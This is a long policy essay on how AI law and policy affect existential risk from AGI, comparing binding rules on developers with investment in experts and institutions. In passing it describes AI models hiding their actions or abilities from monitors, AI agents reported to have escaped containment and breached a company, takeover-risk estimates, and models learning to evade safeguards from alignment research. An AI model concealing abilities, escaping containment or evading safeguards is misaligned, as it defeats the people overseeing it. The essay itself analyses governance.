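# How AI policy affects existential risk from AGI: direct and indirect routes

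## What the direct and indirect routes are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers fear that it could lead to human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. AI policy can lower or raise that risk. It does so directly when, for example, a rule stops a company from releasing a dangerous system. It does so indirectly when it funds research, trains people or changes what a profession regards as normal, and those changes later affect decisions about AGI.

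### AGI, existential risk and AI policy

Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object that the criteria shift each time AI masters another task that seemed to need human intellect. They propose a fixed standard, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. To measure this, they use a theory of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results to divide cognition into ten abilities, each weighted at 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

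*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the standard because, it argues, human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also criticizes a similar definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. These objections matter little for the study of catastrophe, because a system that can do most intellectual work can plan, persuade and do research even if it cannot do physical tasks.

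A loose definition does more harm in a statute. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, counts 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and notes that a legislature's wording determines both what a law covers and what an agency may enforce. It gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which initially defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still lost much of their effectiveness.

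Existential risk has a more settled meaning. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead follows Nick Bostrom in defining it as the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early, or that something permanently and drastically destroys its potential. This includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent tyranny, but excludes a war that kills hundreds of millions if humanity later recovers. Beckstead estimates that an existential risk of x% reduces the expected value of the whole future by x%, which is why people who share his premises care about policies that change the risk by a single percentage point.

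A passage reproduced in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* extends the term "AI policy" to plans that private actors make for long-term AI development. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, defines its field as the study and shaping of norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions. A narrower definition works better for tracing causes. In this sense, AI policy is what governments decide about AI, alone or together, including laws, treaties, spending and new agencies. Company plans and professional norms are then separate from policy, so we can ask whether policy may change them.

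### One law, followed down both routes

Under a hypothetical law, a company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power must have an outside laboratory test it for dangerous abilities before release, and a regulator may block the release.

In the direct route, the law prevents a catastrophe by blocking the release of a model that would have caused one. A company trains a model and submits it for testing. If the laboratory finds that the model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, or that it hides its actions from the people who supervise it, the regulator refuses to approve the release, and the company has to fix the model or shelve it.

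Several things must go right for this to work. The law must still be in force when the dangerous model arrives, and its definition must cover that model. The test must find the danger. The regulator must act on the finding while the company's lawyers and investors press for release, and the company must obey. Even then, a rival in another country may release something equally dangerous a month later. A rule about release also does not protect against a model that causes harm while still inside the company, during training or internal use.

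The law also has indirect effects. Testing laboratories gain customers who are required to use them, so they can hire staff and improve their methods. Engineers learn how to do the testing, and some later move to ministries, foreign regulators or the developers themselves. A foreign government that needs a law quickly copies the text. Developers begin to plan their releases around a test, and after some years a company that skips one looks reckless to its own employees, even where the law does not apply. These effects matter later, for example when a minister has a week to decide about a training run and can call on people who know how to examine it, though none of them directly holds back a model. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, calls them assets for later decisions.

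These indirect effects can also increase the risk. Testing laboratories that depend on developers' fees have an incentive to be lenient. An engineer who learns what makes a model dangerous has usually also learned something about what makes it capable, and can sell that knowledge to a company that is rushing development. Countries that copy the law also copy its mistakes. Developers who expect a standard test may stop looking for dangers it doesn't cover.

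Repealing a law ends its direct effects immediately, but its indirect effects can last longer. Suppose parliament abolishes the law one week before AGI arrives. The power to refuse a release disappears at once, but engineers still have their skills, and foreign copies of the law still bind companies abroad. (A copied law is an indirect effect of the original, although the copy works directly in its own country.) Without the law to sustain them, the engineers' skills and habits would eventually fade, but that would take years.

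### Other ways to draw the line

Another way to separate the two routes is by jurisdiction. By this test, a European government has direct influence when it has legal power over a developer, either because the developer is based in Europe, as DeepMind is, or because it does business there. Its influence is indirect when other countries treat its law as a model, when it bargains in international bodies, or when it takes sides between the United States and China. The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, can be direct or indirect. It is direct when a company applies an EU rule worldwide because one set of procedures is cheaper than several, and indirect when a legislature imitates the EU text, as California appears to have done with the EU's data-protection law. Jurisdiction is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish a ban on a London company's model from a grant to a London university,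 since the British government has authority over both.

*AI & Policy 1/3*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, ranks policies by subject matter instead. Its scale runs from general policies that make governments wiser and more cooperative to policies aimed specifically at transformative AI, meaning AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power. Both kinds could do harm. Better general access to science could help a state build more dangerous weapons. A specific policy could have a clear effect through one well-placed official, but nobody knows how the technology will develop, and warning ministers that AI will be powerful may start an arms race if they overlook the danger that it will be uncontrollable. The post finds no strong reason to think that the best policies cluster at one point on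 the scale. With medium confidence, it favours flexible institutions with good checks and balances, though its author admits that knowing institutional design best may bias this conclusion.

Beckstead's distinction between broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future is close to that scale, but it depends on how specifically the effects can be foreseen. Broad attempts rely on ripple effects that nobody can predict in detail, as when better schooling for talented children leads to discoveries decades later. Targeted attempts aim at something specific, such as stopping an asteroid. Beckstead treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with "teach our children to be good stewards of the future" somewhere between. 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) draws the same contrast between targeted changes, which matter a great deal in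 a few scenarios, and general changes, which help in many.

The best-known argument for broad interventions is historical. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes Beckstead's example of a reader in 1500 who comes across a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to have good long-distance communication. He would have wasted his life trying to design telephones, and would have done better to become a teacher or defend science against its religious and political enemies. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries are misleading because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so we can identify dangers that the man in 1500 could not. Ord adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work. His reply has some force for AGI, because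 companies and governments can already study early versions of the technology, but it has less force for policies that depend on guessing the design of systems nobody has built.

Another approach is to classify interventions by the length of the causal chain. In *Comment on 'What is a 'broad intervention''*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) uses "direct" for a short path to impact and "indirect" for a long one, and "narrow" and "broad" for few or many paths, but doubts that everyone uses the words this way. Bed nets against malaria are direct and narrow because they work through one short path, in which workers hand out the nets, families hang them, and mosquitoes are kept away. Promoting peace is indirect and broad because it could reduce existential risk in many ways, each through a long series of events.

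A plan is less likely to succeed the more steps it requires, but separate paths to the same goal improve its odds. A plan with one path of four steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A plan with four separate paths, each with only a 20% chance, has at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The testing law's direct route resembles the single path, and its side effects resemble the four separate paths. However, this calculation overstates the advantage of the separate paths because it assumes that they fail independently, when one change of government could block several at once. It also ignores paths that end in harm.

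### Where the line runs

For existential risk from AGI, the most useful way to distinguish direct from indirect routes is by mechanism. A policy acts directly when its own terms change what AI developers or states may do, or who decides what they may do. It acts indirectly when it shifts money or people, or changes norms or institutions, and these changes later affect decisions about AGI. Because the terms "direct" and "indirect" describe effects, one policy can act both ways, as the testing law does.

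The main reason to draw the line this way is that direct and indirect effects need different evidence. Judging a direct effect requires knowing whether the policy will still be in force when AGI arrives and whether developers will obey it. Judging an indirect effect requires knowing whether money moved, whether the people it trained stayed in the field, and whether anyone listened to them. Dividing policies by subject matter would mix the two kinds of effect, because a general product-liability law can bind an AGI developer directly, while a grant programme devoted wholly to AGI safety may bind nobody. *Advanced AI Governance* draws a related distinction between the levers an actor holds over AI and the pathways by which other people influence how that actor uses them.

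### Two hard cases

A founding document is a treaty, charter, constitution or first statute that establishes who decides later questions and by what procedure. Suppose ten states sign a treaty creating an international AGI agency and giving each of them one vote. The treaty shifts power as soon as it takes effect, much as the UN Charter did by giving five states a veto. But it affects AGI only when the members vote, perhaps twenty years later, on a question its drafters did not foresee.

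Under the definition above, this is a direct effect because the treaty's own terms change who decides. Someone who counted steps would call it indirect, with good reason. Such documents deserve separate attention because they can last a long time and could easily have been different. Beckstead's example is the US Constitution, which a particular group of men deliberated over and could easily have written differently, and which Americans now find hard to change. He contrasts it with the light bulb, which somebody else would have invented if Edison hadn't. He also warns that people can often see that such a moment matters without knowing which provisions to fight for. Drafters can respond by committing to little and leaving room for revision. *AI & Policy 1/3* cites Britain's Climate Change Act, which sets targets for carbon removal but not the methods, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,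 whose members hold regular review conferences.

A new regulator is hard to classify for a different reason, because its direct and indirect effects depend on each other. It acts directly when it refuses a release, and indirectly when its staff advise parliament, write methods that other countries adopt, or leave for jobs in industry. Inspectors without expertise would approve dangerous models, and experts would learn less if they had no legal power, since they would see only the models that companies chose to show them. Cutting either expertise or legal power therefore reduces both effects. *AI & Policy 1/3* accordingly recommends expert staff, autonomy from government, public support and room to adapt, and gives Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation as an example to follow. It acknowledges that politicians may close a regulator with too much power, and that slow decisions could push development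 to a country less able to handle it.

These definitions don't settle the main dispute, which is over which route carries most of a policy's effect and whether it raises or lowers the risk. A policy's effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. If developers would have tested their models anyway, the invented law's power to refuse releases adds little, though the law may still have trained the people who matter later. The law could also hold back one dangerous model but speed up the next, if its published test results show rivals which abilities to pursue.

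## The view that policy matters mainly through money, people and norms

Some AI governance funders and researchers expect a policy's indirect effects to matter most. They doubt that anyone can write good rules for AGI years before it exists. Whoever writes the rules later will depend on the experts, knowledge and institutions available then, so these funders and researchers want to build those up now. The best-known version of the argument is about research grants, but much of it also applies to laws.

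### Dafoe's model of assets and decisions

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes a two-stage model. Researchers first produce assets, which later, perhaps many years later, help someone make an important decision about AI well. That person could be a head of state, a general, a chief executive, an activist or an AI researcher. The assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent advisers, and the reputation and connections that lead decision-makers to listen to those advisers. A law can also produce such assets, as the testing law would.

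Dafoe contrasts two models of how research is valuable. In the product model, a grant buys a written answer to a specific question. This suits work such as the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, where funders knew from the start what they wanted. In the field-building model, most of the value lies in what the grant does for the researchers and their field. Someone who spends two years on a paper about verifying AI treaties learns the subject, meets others who work on it, gains some authority and may later train junior colleagues. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He thinks the product accounts for a larger share of the value of technical safety research, though still less than half. Both estimates are his informed judgement, and he offers no data for them.

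He thinks the quality of the papers may still matter, because funders may do best to choose projects on their research merits. Governments do this with basic science, even though they justify the spending by the skilled people and new businesses it produces. He also accepts that the product model fits better when a problem is urgent and somebody needs a text, such as the constitution of an important new institution. Even then, he thinks much depends on the drafters' unwritten knowledge.

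Dafoe's main example is the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, see that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have foreseen, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. Dafoe infers that any plan for international control of AI written many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail". He still considers the attempt worthwhile because it leaves experts "in position and ready to formulate a plan".

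This history also shows that prepared experts can guarantee little. They were available in 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union still reached no agreement. By Dafoe's account, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped the report, and Bernard Baruch later distorted the plan and argued for it badly. Groves had both expertise and access, but he made American officials' decisions worse by using his control of nuclear information to persuade them, wrongly, that their country would long remain the only nuclear power.

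*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser's account of grants by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes a more successful case. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on who would control the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. Carter helped draft the bill that the two senators introduced that year, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

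Here foundation money paid for expertise, and the expertise reached lawmakers in time. But Carter and William Perry later wrote, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The report may therefore have improved or sped up a programme that would have existed anyway.

### Institutions that can adapt

The usual reason for preferring assets to rules is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. The early forum post that ranked policies from general to specific argued that governments facing an uncertain future should fix whatever ought to stay the same, let later officials adjust the rest, and make sure those officials have good information and incentives. Its author could not name anything about transformative AI that policy should fix in advance, so the post favoured flexible institutions. The evidence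 was modest, consisting of personal experience in British policy and studies from developing countries, where better government processes had brought change but no single design had worked everywhere.

Recent AI legislation provides better evidence. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have had to pass another bill to lower the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed a regulation much sooner. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. It lets officials decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, but its text regulates models rather than the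 companies that make them, and companies often cannot tell when a modified model counts as a new one.

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) call their alternative "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate well. They would hire technical experts, set up secure ways to share information and learn to evaluate advanced models. This takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably start too late. Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important step, and say that both the EU and the United States struggle to fill critical AI posts.

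Expert opinion can change as quickly as the technology. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, recalls that two or three years earlier, safety researchers generally wanted developers to include alignment research in a model's training data so that the model would understand what people wanted. Many now want to leave it out, because a model can learn from it how to evade safeguards. A law requiring the old practice would now force companies to do something many safety researchers oppose.

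Watney, head of public policy at Coefficient Giving, also thinks governments change policy in bursts. The United States created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a national education programme within a year of Sputnik's launch. A major cyberattack could lead to a similar burst of AI policy, and legislators would then use whatever proposals were available. He wants technically competent people and tested legislative language ready before that happens. Otherwise he expects panic, symbolic laws or rules written by the industry.

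However, people who favour building capacity also need some binding law. Winter and Bullock want laws that require companies to report risks to government and laws that protect employees who disclose dangers. A reporting duty works directly, even if its main purpose is to inform a later decision. Their dispute with people who want strict rules now is therefore partly about which rules to pass first.

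### Credibility earned on today's rules

Advisers need influence as well as knowledge. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a 2022 forum post, sets out an argument about political capital, meaning the credibility, contacts and expertise that people gain by working on legislation. It takes several years to win the trust and supporters needed for an influential job, and every decision on AI gives somebody a chance to earn them. If people who worry about AGI stay away, others will advise governments when it arrives, just as people who once worked on privacy and cybersecurity laws now advise on AI. On this account, even a minor rule about chatbots could matter for AGI because of who helped to write it.

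In a discussion below the post, its author gives some evidence that expertise brings influence. Estonia has more influence in European discussions of digital government than the size of its economy would suggest, and members of the European Parliament give more weight to the colleague who knows and cares most about an issue. These are one person's observations, and they concern ordinary negotiations in which other parties have time to listen.

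The weak point of this view is its assumption that influence carries over from one setting to another. One commenter expects it to, because officials who know about AI gain a reputation as technology experts in general. The post's author replies that reputation may carry over, but regional knowledge and contacts do not. Someone with ten years' experience in Brussels might have little influence in Washington if American officials make the decision. Another commenter would rather work backwards from a good outcome to see what it requires than start by building influence. He also doubts that the EU could act quickly enough in an AGI crisis.

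The post also argues that public policy might be the only effective way to change the industry's norms and culture, because concerned outsiders may gain little control over AGI companies by working inside them. DeepMind had tried and failed to become more independent of Google, and important safety staff had left OpenAI. This is evidence that working inside companies looked less promising than people had hoped, but it doesn't establish that policy can change the culture.

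### Practice, and what it fixes in place

*What is the EU AI Act and why should you care*, a forum post from 2021, describes the Act as a "smoke-test" for AI governance, a first trial that shows whether it works at all. Monitoring AI is very hard, and officials will learn to do it only by trial and error. The European Commission's proposal required every member state to have an authority that would approve high-risk systems and monitor them after release. A European board would settle disputes between the authorities. If governments later needed to monitor transformative AI, the EU would already have institutions with experience, and other countries could learn from their successes and failures.

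This practice is more useful the more closely it resembles the later task. Under the 2021 proposal, officials would have examined specialised systems, such as software that decides whom to promote or helps run an electricity grid. Like the testing law, the proposal did not cover AI that developers built and used internally. Officials would still have learned to read technical documentation and check that people can shut a system down, but they would have learned much less about detecting a model that conceals its abilities. The final Act also covers general-purpose models, which makes the practice more relevant.

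A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection. Institutions that start early may become rigid, and their inertia may lock in features chosen before people understood the problem. The post lends this some support, since it claims that major EU laws, such as those on data protection and chemicals, rarely change much even after decades. (The data-protection law had applied for only three years at the time.) Winter and Bullock also warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. Practice can also make institutions less adaptable, because officials who have spent ten years mastering a procedure have a reason to defend it.

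The commenter still thought the Act was probably good on the whole. Legislators can limit the danger by letting an agency update definitions, or by passing rules that take effect only after a specified event. Watney suggests giving two or three organisations the same mission and letting them try different approaches, as DARPA does with technical projects. He also suggests building technical institutions outside government and bringing them in later if officials need them.

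Flexibility has political drawbacks, though, which help explain why rigid laws exist. A legislature may be least willing to create the adaptable institution that seems best in theory. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update more easily. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. Giving agencies discretion also weakens democratic control, because voters cannot remove an agency's staff.

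### Unused assets and unfriendly users

Many assets will never affect an important decision. Muehlhauser concedes that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance as influential as the work behind the Nunn–Lugar programme. He accepts this because the foundation practises "hits-based giving", in which a few great successes can justify many failures. Winter and Bullock defend public spending in the same way, arguing that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its money would be justified by a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history.

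That reply assumes that a failed measure does nothing. Muehlhauser worries about "sign uncertainty", in which nobody knows whether achieving a goal would help or harm. Tighter regulation in America and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing almost nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 30% chance of producing almost nothing, the expected benefit falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) = 10 units, at $100,000 each.

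Partly because of such doubts, Open Philanthropy favoured researching which goals were worth pursuing and supporting people who might pursue them. It had begun in a similar way in 2015, by building institutions and helping experts enter the field, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. But some uncertainty remains, since the people it supports can also promote harmful policies. Muehlhauser admits that even with work he considers helpful, there is usually some doubt about whether it does more good than harm.

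Governments can also discard assets. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring companies building the most advanced systems to report safety-test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Even so, officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Watney wants such efforts to have supporters in both parties, so that a new administration revises what it inherits instead of dismantling it.

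AGI could also disrupt the politics this approach depends on. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht warns that AGI's effects, including those on the politics of labour, could make most sound, forward-looking policy unlikely. He would protect the general conditions for good policy, such as accountable government and a state that can carry out its decisions. This strategy is still indirect, but it relies less on a reserve of AI specialists, whose advice would achieve little if politicians could no longer act on it.

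Other people may use the assets for bad ends. Winter and Bullock take seriously the possibility that a government would use new regulatory capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic, an AI company, over its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They prefer capacities, such as skill in testing models, that protect citizens without making the state much more threatening. They also want elected officials to supervise the agencies.

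Supervision by elected officials has its own risks. A reader commenting on a shorter version of the essay by Bullock (2026) said that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission. The reader thought that an agency whose leaders the president can fire at will would struggle to build an expert staff. Another reader said the harder problem is deciding when to use the capacity. Winter and Bullock would act once the need for regulation becomes clear, but politicians and companies may disagree about when that is.

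Companies can also build up their own experts. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* warns that once AI safety becomes a political issue, interested parties may fund research meant to sway the debate, as happened with tobacco and climate change. The political-capital argument provides a partial reply. If a government is going to regulate AI anyway, others can still gain influence if people who worry about AGI stay out. This reply is weaker when those people's own campaign puts the subject on the agenda.

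### What would count for or against the view

If the view is right, we would expect officials in an AI emergency to turn to people and draft laws already available, and to make better decisions than officials who have neither. Governments that began monitoring early would notice dangers that latecomers miss. Many of the people who worked on the first AI laws would later hold influential posts and still care about AGI. Public spending on research and training would add experts whom companies and foundations would not have paid for. After a government repeals an AI law, companies would keep many of the practices they learned from it.

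It would count against this view if a president settled an emergency within days without consulting anyone who had prepared for it, or if most of the trained people joined AI companies and helped them move faster. If developers stopped testing as soon as the law stopped requiring it, the legal requirement rather than a norm would have been the main reason they tested. If an early agency could not give up an obsolete procedure, that would count against the argument from practice. Networks and institutions that take ten years to build would also be of little use if AGI arrives in three years.

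Testing this view requires evidence that prepared experts changed a decision. LawAI (2026) reports that on 24 August 2026 it co-hosted a discussion of recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment, including a July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A member of the US House of Representatives gave the keynote. Specialists were therefore available within weeks, but their presence does not show that any official decided differently as a result. A comparison between countries would be more informative. Bullock notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart. If both examine the same dangerous model and the British institute finds nothing that the American one misses, its extra money and staff will have made less difference than this view predicts.

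## The view that binding rules on developers must do the work

Some researchers and campaigners expect enforceable limits to matter most, because experts who find a danger in a model cannot keep it off the market unless somebody has the legal power to stop its developer. They argue that a company in a race has strong reasons to ignore advice and drop good habits, and that a rule can remove those reasons if it also binds the company's rivals. Senator Adam Schiff took this position in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He said voluntary safeguards are hard to sustain because companies that put safety first risk falling behind.

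The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds a reason that applies especially to existential risk. The law usually handles dangerous businesses by making sure someone pays for the harm, through liability, insurance or compensation funds. Nobody can pay compensation for human extinction, so a government has to act beforehand, with licences, tests and the power to halt an activity.

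### Four scenarios and a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025) make a detailed case for strict limits in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began with technical research and field-building and turned towards policy in 2023. They believe that companies are on course to build superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every strategically important activity, without understanding how it works or how to control it. They expect this to lead by default to a loss of control, and probably to extinction. Most of their conclusions depend on this premise, so someone who expects companies to solve the control problem in time would judge their scenarios very differently.

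In the first scenario, Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with little government interference, much as they do now. Barnett and Scher expect companies to race each other and eventually to release highly capable models openly, which would help terrorists make biological weapons. Some people would respond by investing heavily in defensive technology, but Barnett and Scher doubt that this would work, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. They also doubt that governments would continue to interfere so little once AI became militarily important.

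In a US National Project, the American government would race to build advanced AI first and use its lead to control development everywhere. It would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war and keep the technology away from terrorists. It would also have to control the systems it built, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own officials from seizing power.

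Under Threat of Sabotage, countries slow each other down by threatening to damage rival projects. This works only while they can detect and reach those projects. Both are probably easy today, when training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to keep out terrorists while still letting in rival states.

Barnett and Scher prefer a fourth scenario, which has two stages. Countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development everywhere. Later they use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until researchers had good grounds for confidence that work could resume safely. That might take decades. The two rate the danger in each scenario as follows:

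| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements about how dangerous each scenario would be if it happened. They leave out how likely it is, though Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation among the halt's drawbacks. If a campaign for a halt had only a tiny chance of success, the same effort might reduce risk more by making one of the worse scenarios slightly safer. The medium rating for lock-in also matters, because an authority able to police computing worldwide would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

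A halt would require governments to agree that the danger is real, control specialised AI chips, and monitor computing after the halt began. They would also need to prevent the theft of the algorithms behind AI models and of model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Barnett and Scher present most of this as open questions, among about 400 they list across all the scenarios. They concede that a halt is not a complete strategy, since someone would still have to use the time to learn how to build AI safely.

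Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the Off Switch, since it would let humanity stop if it later decided to. This resembles Winter and Bullock's proposal to build the ability to regulate before deciding on the rules. But Winter and Bullock want a capacity that could serve many policies, while Barnett and Scher already expect to need a specific policy.

### Political will

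Supporters of enforceable limits must explain why governments have adopted so few. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that most powerful people do not believe the problem exists. Its author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. In the United States, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The author counts roughly three who push for safety even when doing so harms or isolates them.

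The post also reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The measure is crude because an organisation can discuss loss of control without using those words, but the gap is very large. Industry also has far more access to officials. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

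To show what political will could achieve, the post cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He compared a world like today's, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place, with one with a slowdown and a strong, enforced international agreement. He tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in the first and 7% in the second, a relative reduction of 84%. He has since estimated a smaller reduction. The post treats the direction as more important than the numbers, which rest on one researcher's judgement.

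The post's own evidence weakens its argument that research is no longer the constraint. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice in the industry would score 59%. Enforcement could therefore bring a large improvement, but the remaining 41 points would require practices that no company has yet adopted, and some of these may need research. The author accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but replies that political will provides time to find out.

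The post recommends advocacy, an indirect route that changes what officials believe in the hope that they will later pass and enforce a law. The author admits to an interest in this conclusion, since CeSIA does advocacy. The post cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that advocates must repeat themselves, though the small effect could also mean that advocacy is a weak tool.

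### From a threshold to a stop order

Even if advocates get a legislature to pass a binding rule, it can fail at any of the same five steps as the testing law: coverage, detection, testing, the decision to refuse a licence or order a halt, and obedience.

Legislators usually define coverage by the computing power used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. A company can estimate this number before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured. But the number is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods can make a threshold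 obsolete, as DeepSeek's cheap training run would have done to SB 1047's cost threshold.

Officials could lower the threshold in response, if the law lets them. An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses the same 10²⁶ figure. Under it, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. A threshold set in dollars is even less stable. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a bill that covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, the bill would stop covering models of the same size. It also applies only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, so it seems to miss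 a model that a company keeps for its own use.

A regulator may not learn of a dangerous model, because companies train models in private and officials know mostly what companies tell them. Representative George Whitesides said in August 2026 that Washington was "essentially flying blind" about how fast AI was taking over the work of building AI. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes his bill, which would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures, including how much work no human had reviewed. The evaluations would remain voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline them. Chip monitoring would depend less on companies' honesty, but it would work only for computing that a government knows about.

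Testing requires staff and methods. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. An understaffed agency must either delay every release or approve some without adequate testing. The institute also questions creating a private testing industry from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government might test their models faster and more independently. Even a well-staffed agency may miss a danger if the model hides it. The Kill Switch bill would allow an emergency order when a system conceals its abilities from its monitors, but officials could issue the order only after someone noticed the concealment.

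Someone must have the authority and courage to act when a test finds a danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with stricter conditions. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, and only a federal judge could order the suspension.

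The word "imminent" could make both texts hard to apply. A model may be dangerous mainly because it will help build a more capable successor that nobody can control. An official might have good evidence of this and still be unable to prove that catastrophe was close. Political pressure also makes the decision harder. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His commerce secretary would have to find the opposite to act. The CeSIA post predicts similar reluctance in Europe, where regulators have barely enforced the Digital Services Act against social media companies.

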